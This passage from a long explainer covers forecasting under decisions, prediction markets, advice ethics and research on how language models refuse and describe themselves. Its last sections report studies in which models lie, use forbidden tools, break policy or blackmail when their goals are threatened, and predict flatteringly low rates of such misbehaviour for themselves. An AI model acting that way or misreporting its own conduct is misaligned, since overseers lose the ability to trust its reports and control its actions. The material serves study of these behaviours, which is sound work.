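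The outcome can also cause the decision. Suppose a climate treaty has no effect on emissions, but voters demand one whenever emissions rise and the weather gets frightening. Emissions would then be higher in worlds with a treaty than in worlds without one.

Dynomight considers several partial solutions. If people bet on a company's share price two years after it fires its chief executive, the later price can't have caused the firing, but both could still have a hidden common cause, such as a new owner who hates the chief executive and plans to wreck the company anyway. A close election is almost random, so bets that count only after a very close result come closer to measuring the winner's effect, although a close result may cause trouble of its own. Bettors could also forecast the outcome separately for recessions and normal times, but somebody has to know which variables to separate the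 forecasts by.

The reliable solution is to make the decision at random some of the time. For example, a decision maker can roll a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, she cancels all the bets and decides as she likes. If it lands on 20, she flips a coin to decide and the bets count. Since the bets count only when the coin decides, the prices should reflect the effects of the decision. Dynomight would not want NATO to decide on no-fly zones this way.

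Dynomight later made the argument with two coins in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. ("Futarchy" is the economist Robin Hanson's name for government by such markets.) Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Each coin has a market. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price, pays the people who bet on that coin $1 if it lands heads, and refunds everyone in the other market.

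If traders might find out which version coin B is before the market closes, its contracts are worth more than coin A's. If it turns out to be the tails version, its price falls, nobody flips it, and the bettors get their money back, but if it is the heads version, they win. If traders are certain to find out, P(heads | coin B is flipped) is close to 100%, although P(heads | do(flip coin B)) is only 59%. Anyone who has to choose a coin now should choose A, even though the early prices favour B.

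*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts that Bolton Bailey, a user of the site Manifold, set up this market. Traders did bid coin B well above coin A. The organiser then revealed what coin B was, and the prices were right by the time the market closed.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that early prices like these are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information arrives, and only then does someone decide. To avoid this, he proposes announcing the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the date of the decision is uncertain, a new market can open before each possible date, with "wait" as one of the options.

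The two are closer than their titles suggest. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says that decision makers want causal estimates but these markets give conditional ones. The remaining disagreement is about how often the gap between the two kinds of estimate can be made small in practice. Hanson's advice resembles FutureSearch's conditions about context and timing and has the same weakness. In the no-fly-zone market, it would require traders to know how aggressive NATO's leaders were, which the leaders may have good reasons to hide.

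### Forecasting worlds that can run again

Rare events leave few results to score, and nobody can rerun 2026 with a different law. In November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, got around this by having 24 models forecast two computer games and a simulated epidemic. The method has four steps:

1. Run a simulated world to a chosen point and save it.
2. Write a text report on its state and history.
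3. Give a model the report and ask for forecasts.
4. Run the world onwards from the saved point, usually 1,000 times, with different random numbers each time. The share of runs in which an event happens is its true probability, q.

If a model's forecast is f, its error is (f − q)². This is the Brier score without the part that comes from chance. For rare events, the researchers used a logarithmic score instead. Each simulator supplied the main test of one kind of forecast:

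| Simulator | Kind of forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis, a city-building game | Rare events | Will there be a nuclear meltdown in the next three game years? |
| FreeCiv, a strategy game | Conditional | Will one civilisation take a city from another, given that they have gone to war? |
| Starsim, an epidemic model | Interventional | How many people will catch the disease if half of them get a vaccine on day 21? |

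### Rare events

In Micropolis, the researchers let 15 cities run without a mayor and asked each model 3,000 yes-or-no questions. For 940 of them, the true probability was above zero but no more than 5%, and it averaged 1.5%. Every model overestimated these events, with average forecasts ranging from 5% to 30%, though the more capable models did so less. Answering "5%" every time would have beaten all 24 models, but only someone who already knew that all the events were rare would do that. Sixteen models beat a fairer baseline, which was how often the same events happened in the other cities.

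This result comes closest to mistaking a possible event for a likely one. A 30% chance is some way below "likely", but a reader who sees 30% for an event with a 1.5% chance will prepare as if it were 20 times as likely as it is.

Part of the overestimate comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose two events look the same in the report but have true probabilities of 1% and 19%. A forecaster who gives both 10% is perfectly calibrated, but if we score only the rarer event, the forecaster seems to overestimate its probability tenfold. In FreeCiv, even the base rate (the average for similar questions in other games) gave 17% on rare events whose true average was 2%. The models averaged between 13% and 34%.

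The models also made the opposite error in FreeCiv. On 50 questions where the event was at least 95% likely, no model did better than a constant forecast of 50%. On questions where the true probability was between 5% and 95%, the models' forecasts averaged 31%, while the true probabilities averaged 50%. Their main problem in that game was that they could hardly tell which events were likely, which is different from exaggerating remote possibilities. They did much better on such questions in Micropolis, where 23 of 24 models beat a constant 50%.

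The Micropolis prompt may have made the models slightly less careful with small probabilities. In it, the researchers told the models that their forecasts would be graded by Brier score. Under that score, giving a 1.5% event a probability of 5% adds only 0.035², or about 0.0012, to the expected error. The researchers didn't test whether a different score would have made the models more careful. They also excluded 826 questions about events that never happened in 1,000 runs, although some of those events may have been merely possible too.

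The models' forecasts of quantities, by contrast, tended to be too low. When they predicted numbers 150 turns ahead in FreeCiv, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture, the result was above their 75th percentile 56% of the time, when it should have been at most 25%. For forecasts 20 weeks ahead on historical records of measles in the United States, the result was above that percentile 82% of the time. The models gave too much probability to rare events that a question named, but too little to large numbers that they had to come up with themselves.

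### Updating on a fact

In the main FreeCiv test, a model forecast how likely an event was. The researchers then told it one fact about the next 30 game turns, such as a war between two civilisations or the loss of three cities, and asked for the forecast again. The correct answer for the second forecast was the share of runs in which the event happened, counting only runs where the fact was true.

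On the 185 questions where the fact should have moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But on average across all 400 questions, they would have done about as well by keeping their first answer, because their changes were the wrong size. For example, if a fact should raise a probability from 20% to 30%, a model that raises it to 60% has moved in the right direction but ends up three times as far from the correct probability as it started.

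Models did worst when the fact and the question were about the same quantity, such as when the fact was that a civilisation had lost three cities and the question was how many it would have later. On these 56 questions, 23 of the 24 models made their forecasts worse by updating. Their updates were not consistently too large or too small, so telling models to update less wouldn't solve the problem. Most of the error was there before the update. A forecaster who knew the true starting probability and ignored the fact would have had an error of 0.015, compared with the models' average of 0.119.

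Neither confusion explains this. Some of the facts were decisions, such as going to war, and a war can be evidence of other things. Because these questions asked for conditional forecasts, a model should have treated the war as evidence as well as a cause. The models usually got the direction of the evidence right but misjudged its strength.

### Forecasting under a vaccination programme

In Starsim, the models read a report on a disease spreading among 5,000 people. They then forecast how many more would catch it by day 40 or day 60. In some versions, a quarter, half or 90% of the population received a vaccine on day 21 that cut the chance of infection per exposure by 95%. There were four such epidemics, which differed only in how easily the disease spread. In the slowest one, the true median results by day 40 were:

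| Share vaccinated | New infections |
|---|---|
| None | 1,669 |
| 25% | 863 |
| 50% | 388 |
| 90% | 55 |

The models took the vaccine into account. All 23 that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored it, and 22 did better than they would have by repeating their own no-vaccine forecasts. More capable models were generally more accurate, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best.

By day 40, the forecasts were still off by an average of 239 people at 25% vaccine coverage and 78 people at 90%, beyond the error that chance made unavoidable. The error at 90% was smaller in absolute terms but larger relative to the true medians, which averaged about 150 infections at 90% coverage and about 1,240 at 25%. These errors can reflect mistakes about the vaccine's effect, about how the epidemic would have developed without it, or both. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a standard set of epidemic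 equations that used just the numbers printed in the report.

The Starsim results don't show that the models can distinguish what a decision causes from what it indicates. In a real epidemic, a government might vaccinate 90% of people because cases were rising alarmingly, so a large programme would suggest a bad outbreak, much as the pause suggested a shock. In Starsim, the researchers applied every level of vaccination to the same epidemics, so the size of the programme indicated nothing about how bad the outbreak was. The report also contained the facts about how the disease spread. Confusing conditional and interventional forecasts would therefore have caused a model to make almost no errors.

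ForecastBench-Sim therefore doesn't test for the mistake in FutureSearch's example. Testing for it would require a simulated government that reacts to hidden events, and a model that has to answer both a conditional and an interventional question about the same law. Lee and colleagues have the parts for such a test, but they asked the two kinds of question in different simulators.

We can't say that models handle interventions better than rare events, because the simulators differ in difficulty and the procedures differed too. Micropolis prompts contained 50 yes-or-no questions and assigned the model the role of an expert forecaster. Starsim prompts contained one question and no role, and the researchers planned to take the median of three answers. The reports also left out much of what was in the saved games, so nobody could have reached zero error.

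The models also did very little reasoning. The researchers chose the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could, and Claude Opus 5 used an average of only 342 reasoning tokens per Starsim question. When they raised the setting by one level for seven models on 200 FreeCiv questions, five improved slightly, but all seven still did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. This check was small and covered only the game where the models were weakest, so it doesn't show how well they would forecast rare events or vaccination with more reasoning.

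## Advice to a person who still has to choose

Suppose a smoker who has tried to quit ten times asks a chatbot, "Will I manage to quit smoking?" The chatbot could reply with a base rate or explain what each course of action would change.

On the invented figures from earlier, her chance of success is zero if she doesn't try, 4% if she tries alone and 12% if she joins a programme. Suppose a quarter of smokers like her don't try this year, half try alone and a quarter join a programme. The base rate is then 0.25 × 0% + 0.5 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 5%.

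"About 5% of smokers with your record manage it" is a fair forecast, but like Maya's 55%, it averages over a choice the person still has to make. "Joining a programme would triple your chances" helps with the choice but leaves out that 88% of the people who join are still smoking a year later.

She can't learn from either answer where she is likely to fail. Suppose 40% of the people who join attend every session, and 24% of them quit. The other 60% drop out, and only 4% of them quit, which is no better than trying alone. The average is still 12%. If the higher rate comes from attendance itself, and not from the determination of the people who attend, then whether she keeps attending matters as much as whether she joins.

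A better answer would give both the odds and the options: "Any one attempt will probably fail, but you can improve your chances. Of 100 people like you who stop on their own, about 4 are still off cigarettes a year later. With a programme it's about 12, and about 24 for people who go to every session. Most people drop out of the programme, so you might ask a friend to go with you. You could phone the clinic tonight."

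### Professor Procrastinate

The smoker will probably drop out if she joins. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this kind of prediction should count against a choice, usually with the example of Professor Procrastinate.

In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to review a paper she will soon present as a job talk. If he agrees and writes the review, she will get a first-rate job offer. If he declines, she will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If he agrees and doesn't write it, she will get no offer. He is able to write the review, but if he agrees to do it, he won't write it.

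Possibilists think that only what he *can* do counts. The best thing he can do is agree and write the review, so he should agree. Actualists think that what he *would* do counts too. If he agreed, the student would end up with nothing, so he should decline.

Each view has an awkward consequence. A possibilist has to tell the professor to agree even though this will lead to the worst outcome, however terrible that outcome is. Under actualism, people can escape a duty by being unreliable. In an extreme case from the encyclopedia, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say that he should kill one, even though he could easily kill nobody.

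Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who defended actualism in 1986, accept that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to agree and then write the review. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in the blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. The reason for declining is that he wouldn't write the review, so if he did agree and write it, that reason would disappear.

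*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), from the same blog, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting which options to compare. Declining is better if the professor is comparing only "agree" and "decline", but agreeing and writing is best if he is comparing plans for the whole week. The drawback of this solution is that he ought to agree and write, yet it isn't true that he ought to agree.

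### Between "can" and "would"

Several philosophers have looked for a middle position. In Douglas Portmore's version, called securitism, the professor's relevant options are those he could bring about by what he intends now. He should agree to write the review if a firm plan made today would get it written, and decline if he would fail whatever he resolved today. Portmore doesn't count plans that work only through attitudes a person shouldn't have. For example, someone who would eat a healthy dinner only if he irrationally believed that his life depended on it has no duty to eat one.

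Cohen and Timmerman (2023), in *Probabilism*, argue that there is no fact yet about what a person would freely do later, only a probability. They recommend choosing the action with the highest expected value. Suppose the student gets a first-rate offer worth 10 if the professor agrees to write the review and does, no offer if he agrees and doesn't, and a second-rate offer worth 6 if he declines. If p is the probability that he writes the review after agreeing, then agreeing is worth 10p, so he should agree only if p is above 60%. If declining would leave the student with an offer worth only 1, he should agree whenever p is above 10%.

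The claim that free choice requires an open future is controversial, but an adviser can use the calculation without accepting it, because an adviser has only probabilities to work with. The complaint that unreliable people get off too easily still has some force, since a lazier professor has a lower p.

Michael McKinsey proposes ranking the professor's duties. His primary duty is to agree and write the review, and if he isn't going to do that, his secondary duty is to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have not yet reached a consensus on which of these views is right.

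### An adviser who knows the professor's habits

Suppose the professor asks a chatbot whether to agree, and it has a record of his last ten promised reviews, of which he wrote two. With the first set of values, agreeing is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 and declining is worth 6. The views then give these answers:

| View | What the adviser needs to know | What the professor should do |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilism | Whether he can write the review | Agree and write it |
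| Actualism | Whether he would write it | Decline, judging by his record |
| Jackson and Pargetter's actualism | Which options he is comparing | Decline, if the question is only whether to agree |
| Securitism | Whether a plan made now would get it written | Agree if there is such a plan, otherwise decline |
| Probabilism | How likely he is to write it, and the stakes | Decline at 20%, agree above 60% |
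| McKinsey's ranking | Which outcomes are better, and what he will do | Agree and write it, or failing that, decline |

The adviser's own duty may differ from the professor's. Some possibilists say that a friend should tell him to decline, even though he ought to agree, because his declining is the best result the friend can bring about. Fred Feldman compares this to advising a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right.

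That would be a poor policy for a chatbot, because the chatbot would be telling users things it considers false. The policy would also conflict with the honesty rules in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which forbid Anthropic's Claude models from creating false impressions.

The chatbot can be useful without settling the dispute. It can say that agreeing and writing would be best, that agreeing and not writing would be worst, and that he has written only two of his last ten reviews. Then it can ask what he could do today to make himself more likely to write this one. If promising the student a date and booking Thursday morning would raise his chance of writing it to 80%, agreeing would be worth 8 and he should agree. If nothing he can think of would help, he should decline. Securitism and probabilism are the most useful views for an adviser because they lead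 the adviser to ask this question.

The smoker's case is easier. If she joins the programme and drops out, she is no worse off than if she had tried alone, apart from the fee. So the fact that she will probably fail is hardly a reason not to join. Predicted failure should stop someone from starting only if a failed attempt would do enough harm, as breaking the promise would in the professor's case.

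### Do people treat predictions as binding?

Telling people what they will probably do might also change what they do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) studied a related effect with 1,305 people in four online experiments based on a puzzle called Newcomb's paradox.

Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always contained $1. The researchers said that an AI had already predicted each person's choice, and that Box B contained $3 if the AI had predicted "only Box B" and nothing if it had predicted "both". Since the contents were fixed, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more, either $4 instead of $3 or $1 instead of nothing.

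In the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B, giving up the guaranteed dollar. When a random wheel decided the contents instead, 26 of 100 did. The gap was larger in the second study, where 42% to 45% took only Box B with the AI and 15% did without it. No AI had actually predicted anything, and participants chose without being told a prediction.

Naito and Shirado think that the AI led more people to treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. On that reasoning, if the AI's accuracy is a, taking only Box B is worth 3a dollars and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − a) dollars, so taking only Box B is better only if a is above two-thirds. But participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, which makes taking only Box B worth $1.86 and taking both worth $2.14. People who took only Box B also rated the AI about as accurate as people who took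 both.

So faith in the AI's accuracy can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that people also differ in how strongly they tie what they do to what they expected to do, but they inferred this rather than measuring it directly.

The effect also appears when a human makes the prediction. In the third study, people read three everyday scenarios with the same structure, including one about a job interview. They chose the equivalent of "only Box B" 37% of the time when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when nobody had.

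In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the AI's prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI always predicted "both", so Box B was always empty. Even in the last round, 31% of this group took only Box B and earned nothing. That share had fallen since the first round, which made the AI's fixed prediction more accurate. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but a simpler explanation is that people learned the box was empty.

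These experiments show that some people will give up money because they believe a system has predicted their choice. They don't show that hearing "you will probably relapse" makes someone more likely to relapse, because nobody in the experiments heard a prediction before choosing. The prediction also determined what was in the box, whereas a chatbot's forecast has no effect on a smoker's craving unless she lets it discourage her. A more direct test would be to give some smokers only the base rate and others the base rate with their options, and count how many in each group phoned a clinic.

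### How often people follow a chatbot's advice

A blurred answer can do more harm if people follow it, and most people in a trial by the UK AI Security Institute said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies.

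Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The rate was slightly higher when the chatbot had their personal details (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). It was still above 60% for the advice with the highest stakes, which the researchers judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested actions were.

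Following the advice benefited people little. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards than those who discussed a hobby, and by the follow-up there was no difference between the groups.

The figures are self-reported, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. "Following" could also mean something as small as going for a walk. The trial didn't compare forecasts with advice, so we don't know how many people would take "you probably won't manage it" as a suggestion not to try. But if even a small share do, a chatbot with millions of users could discourage many people from attempts worth making.

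### Do models leave the decision to the user?

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HUMANAGENCYBENCH*, tested whether chatbots support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future deliberately through their actions. The benchmark has six dimensions, each with 500 invented user messages that GPT-4.1 wrote and screened. Another model, o3, graded the replies. Each reply started with 10 points and lost some for each listed fault, down to a minimum of zero. These are the average scores of 20 models from 2024 and 2025, as a percentage of the maximum:

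| Dimension | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Ask for crucial information that is missing | 12.8% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accept the user's unusual priorities | 41.6% |
| Correct Misinformation | Point out a false claim in the message | 30.7% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Avoid making a major life decision for the user | 38.7% |
| Encourage Learning | Guide the user without giving away the answer | 30.5% |
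| Maintain Social Boundaries | Decline to become a partner or a personal adviser | 37.2% |

Defer Important Decisions is the most relevant to leaving a choice with the user. In these messages, a user asks the model to make an important decision, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. Models deferred so consistently in early tests that the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. Anthropic's models then averaged 60.7%, Google's 42.5%, Meta's 30.3%, xAI's 21.4% and OpenAI's 21.2%. OpenAI's own models ranged from 2.1% for GPT-4.1-Mini to 48.8% for o3, which also graded the replies. A typical reply expressed hesitation before recommending a course of action.

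Three other dimensions matter indirectly. A model may need to ask questions to find out what the user's options are, and a user with false beliefs about those options can't compare them properly. A model that replaces the user's priorities with its own has made part of the decision for them. Anthropic's models scored lowest on this last dimension, Avoid Value Manipulation, at 23.3%. But the test used odd priorities, such as a preference for palindromic numbers over money, so it may not predict how a model treats someone who would rather have free time than a promotion.

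The grades are reasonably reliable. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people grade 900 of the replies, and o3 agreed with their average grade better than individual people did. Agreement was highest on Defer Important Decisions. But the models are out of date, and whether a recommendation takes a decision away from anyone is debatable. A user who hears "I'd take the job, because you said the commute is making you ill" can still turn it down. The UK trial suggests that many people wouldn't, which is a reason to explain a recommendation and say what would change it.

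"Only you can decide that" leaves the decision with the smoker, but she also needs to know what a programme would change. Someone would have to score separately whether a reply tells her that.

### What could have been done and what was foreseeable

People also ask about choices they can no longer make. Askell and colleagues discuss someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time, and who asks whether they could have done something differently. They say Claude shouldn't necessarily claim that nothing could have been done, but could point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief shows how much they cared.

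This works because the question has two parts. One is whether the owner had an option that would have saved the pet. The other is how likely the illness was on the evidence the owner had. Suppose a cat ate a little less than usual for two days, and only 1 in 200 cats that do this have the illness. A visit to the vet would have saved the cat, so its survival was up to the owner. But the owner had little reason to expect the illness, and most careful owners would have waited.

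A model that blurs the two will either say, falsely, that nothing could have been done or wrongly imply that because the death was preventable, the owner should have prevented it.

The comforting answer depends on the facts, though. If the cat had refused all food for a week, the danger was clear at the time, and blaming hindsight would be misleading. The model could still truthfully say that the owner is grieving because they cared. It should find out what the owner saw before saying that nobody could have known.

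### When "it's up to you" is an evasion

A chatbot can say "it's up to you" to avoid giving an answer. Askell and colleagues call being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone "epistemic cowardice". They also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, even risky ones, while expressing any concerns. A model can do this without being vague by telling the smoker that joining a programme is her decision and would triple her chances of quitting, and by recommending that she join.

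You can spot the evasion by checking whether the answer names an action and its expected effect. "Whether you quit is up to you" gives neither, while "You could phone the clinic tonight, and joining would raise your chance from 4% to 12%" gives both. Sometimes a model can't estimate the effect, and its answer should then make that clear.

A model can have good reasons to leave out a probability. Askell and colleagues mention a person with a difficult diagnosis who may want to talk about it without hearing how likely a treatment is to work. A smoker might likewise want help with tonight's craving rather than a statistic. The model can leave the probability out in such cases, as long as it doesn't imply that success is likely.

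The more serious objection is that "it's up to you" can blame people for things they don't control. If quitting is up to the smoker, failing to quit seems to be her fault. But by the conditions for control, quitting is up to her only to a small degree. Even among people who attend every session, 76% are still smoking a year later, so her failure would be poor evidence that she hadn't tried.

Some people lack options an adviser takes for granted. A person's nearest programme may be two hours away, or its sessions may clash with her night shift. In that case joining isn't up to her, although it may be up to her employer to change the shift or to the health service to open a clinic nearby. A chatbot that doesn't know her circumstances should ask whether she could get to the sessions before telling her the choice is hers.

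## What models say about themselves

Models also make claims about their own abilities and behaviour, often with the same ambiguous verbs. Suppose Maya's school runs a chatbot that helps students with the exam timetable, and she asks it to show her next month's exam paper. It could give any of these answers:

| Answer | What would make it true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't." | The chatbot has no access to the paper, so it would fail even if it tried. | Have the school tell it to open the paper, and see whether it succeeds. |
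| "I'm not allowed to." | A rule from the school or the developer forbids it. | Read the rules. |
| "I won't." | It keeps the paper back, at least for the rest of this conversation. | Let the conversation run on and see. |
| "I probably wouldn't." | It shows the paper in fewer than half of such conversations. | Run many such conversations and count. |
| "I might." | Nothing rules out that it will show the paper. | Look for a single case where it does. |

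Several of these statements can be true at once. If the chatbot has access to the paper and shares it in 2 of every 100 conversations despite a rule against sharing it, then "I'm not allowed to", "I probably wouldn't" and "I might" are all true, but "I can't" is false.

One leak is enough to show that "I might" is true. Any number of clean runs can only put a limit on the risk, not rule it out. If the true rate were 0.3%, 1,000 runs would have about a 95% chance of including at least one leak, so 1,000 clean runs suggest that the rate is lower.

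"I can't" is the easiest to misread, because it can mean "I'm not allowed to" as well as "I'm not able to". If a chatbot says "I can't show you the paper" because it isn't allowed to, a head teacher may conclude that it has no access to the paper and leave the file where it is.

### Inability and unwillingness in refusals

In *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues made an early attempt to sort refusals by reason. They collected refusals from public datasets for training chatbots, and annotators labelled more than 8,600 examples using suggestions from GPT-4o. The 16 categories are split between "cannot", which covers missing skills, missing information and formats the model can't produce, and "should not", which covers matters such as privacy, the law and a developer's instructions.

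The researchers gave up on making the categories mutually exclusive because one request can fall into several. For example, a text-only model asked for an obscene picture can't draw it and also shouldn't. If the model replies "I can't create images", that is true, but the user still doesn't know whether it would comply if it had an image generator.

The scheme also counts questions about whether a future event will happen as "cannot", because nobody knows the answer. That is reasonable if the user wants a definite yes or no. But the reply "I can't predict whether Maya will pass" is wrong about what the model can do, since the model could give a probability, such as 55%.

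Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, counted the reasons that models give when they refuse. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies. (On a sample of 77 refusals, it chose the same reason as human annotators 94% of the time.) The models refused 77% of the requests:

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Closest short answer |
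|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% | "I won't." |
| No reason | 23% | None |
| The model's rules forbid it | 6% | "I'm not allowed to." |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% | "I can't." |

The last figure would surely be higher for ordinary requests, where models more often lack a tool or a fact. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. The study classified what models wrote, so it can't show whether the stated reason caused the refusal.

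None of the 16 models hedged its refusals, yet they complied at least partly with 21% of the requests. A model can firmly refuse one harmful request and carry out another, so a user can't infer from a flat "I won't" that the model would refuse every similar request.

### Two kinds of refusal inside a model

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared how models represent "I don't know" and "I shouldn't". They built 213 sets of four closely matched questions. An invented set in the same style could start "How can I find the phone number of" and end in these ways:

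| | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the mayor of Atlantis? | the mayor's office in Boston? |
| Safety | a witness in my trial? | the court's front desk? |

For each kind of refusal, the researchers subtracted a model's hidden state on the answerable question from its hidden state on the refused one, and averaged the differences. (The modal difference vectors described earlier come from the same kind of subtraction.) This gave one direction for knowledge refusals and one for safety refusals. The researchers then measured how similar the two directions were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. At the layer where they were most similar, the similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models tested.

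A simple classifier trained to spot safety refusals also spotted knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

Knowledge refusals and safety refusals separated most clearly in the last layers. There, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the two directions favoured words such as "presently" for knowledge refusals and "illegal" and "privacy" for safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

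If they are right, the reason a model gives for refusing may depend less on the original cause than it appears to. The evidence for that order is suggestive but not conclusive, because the lopsided overlap was already present in early layers, so the two kinds differed there too. The main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers had trained three of the six to refuse. The knowledge questions also covered only missing facts, not missing tools or access, so they provide little evidence about the chatbot that can't open Maya's exam paper.

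### Does a model know how it tends to behave?

When a model says "I probably wouldn't", it is predicting its own behavior. It could base this prediction on information about itself that outsiders lack, which philosophers call privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of knowing you are hungry without watching yourself eat. Or the model could base the prediction on what it has learned about AI assistants in general, which anyone else could do too.

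A model's privileged access to its own states is easy to confuse with inference from its own text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* discusses an earlier finding that a model could report its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens. But after being asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting. It was probably judging by the sentence, as any reader could. A November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

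Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the most thorough test of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations, which measured:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- accuracy on factual questions
- giving up a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong answer because a marking scheme rewards it
- using forbidden tools under pressure
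- lying under pressure
- breaking an airline's booking policy
- passing airline customers on to a human
- harmful acts such as blackmail when the model's goals are under threat.

The 12 model entries were six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

In the third evaluation, for example, a model answered questions on many subjects, and the user then insisted on a wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject. Separately, they asked the model to predict those rates, and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means the predictions don't help tell a high rate from a low one.

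They then put the same questions in a form that left the model itself out, by asking about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the model under test. These are the average correlations:

| What the answering model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
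| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Models' self-predictions were almost useless when the models were given only a description. Giving them the exact items helped, but no more than it did when they were asked about AI agents in general (the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance). The best predictor in the study was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of +0.53 and required no questions.

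Models didn't make special use of their own records either. When a model was given a record of its measured behaviour in other situations, its self-predictions reached +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions reached +0.28 when it was given the same record and told which model the record described.

These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because self-predictions could then capture nothing specific to one model. Models were nearly alike in factual knowledge, where only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model. On the airline policy, as much as 97% was model-specific, but self-predictions from the exact items reached only +0.11. That figure is noisy because it rests on seven situations per model, and the predictions were based on only the start of what became a long conversation.

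Blandfort and Pawar also found that, after they accounted for the other models' behaviour, self-predictions from the exact items still had a small correlation (+0.12) with what the model did. That could reflect self-knowledge or a careful reading of the items. The larger models did no better on average, but the comparison wasn't precise enough to rule out a small improvement. Some of the safest models never misbehaved in certain evaluations, so there were no differences to predict.

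### The flattering bias

One clear effect of asking models about themselves was that they predicted better results than they did for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that were 15 percentage points lower when given only a description and 9 points lower when given the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high score is good, they predicted higher scores for themselves.

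The self-predictions were also too low compared with the measured behaviour, by 19 points on average and by 42 points for the use of forbidden tools. In the blackmail evaluation, models predicted a rate very close to zero even when given the full scenario.

The researchers added the comparison with AI agents in general after seeing the results, so it deserves a little less weight than the planned tests. They also can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't know how it behaves from one that knows but gives a misleading answer. Either way, a user who hears "I would never delete a file without asking" has learned roughly how AI assistants describe themselves. The best ways to find out how often this one deletes files without asking are to test it or look at tests of similar models.

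### Training on a model's own record

Perhaps models describe themselves badly because nobody has taught them how. Blandfort and Pawar therefore trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. They showed the model sample questions, asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes", and supplied the number from its record as the correct answer.

They tested the result on a tendency to say yes: how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when "yes" affirms it than when "no" does. Training changed this tendency while the models were learning to predict it. In the table, the first three columns of numbers are correlations, and the last is the average size of the change in behaviour:

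| Model | Predicting itself before training | Predicting its new behaviour after training | Match with its old behaviour after training | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | -0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

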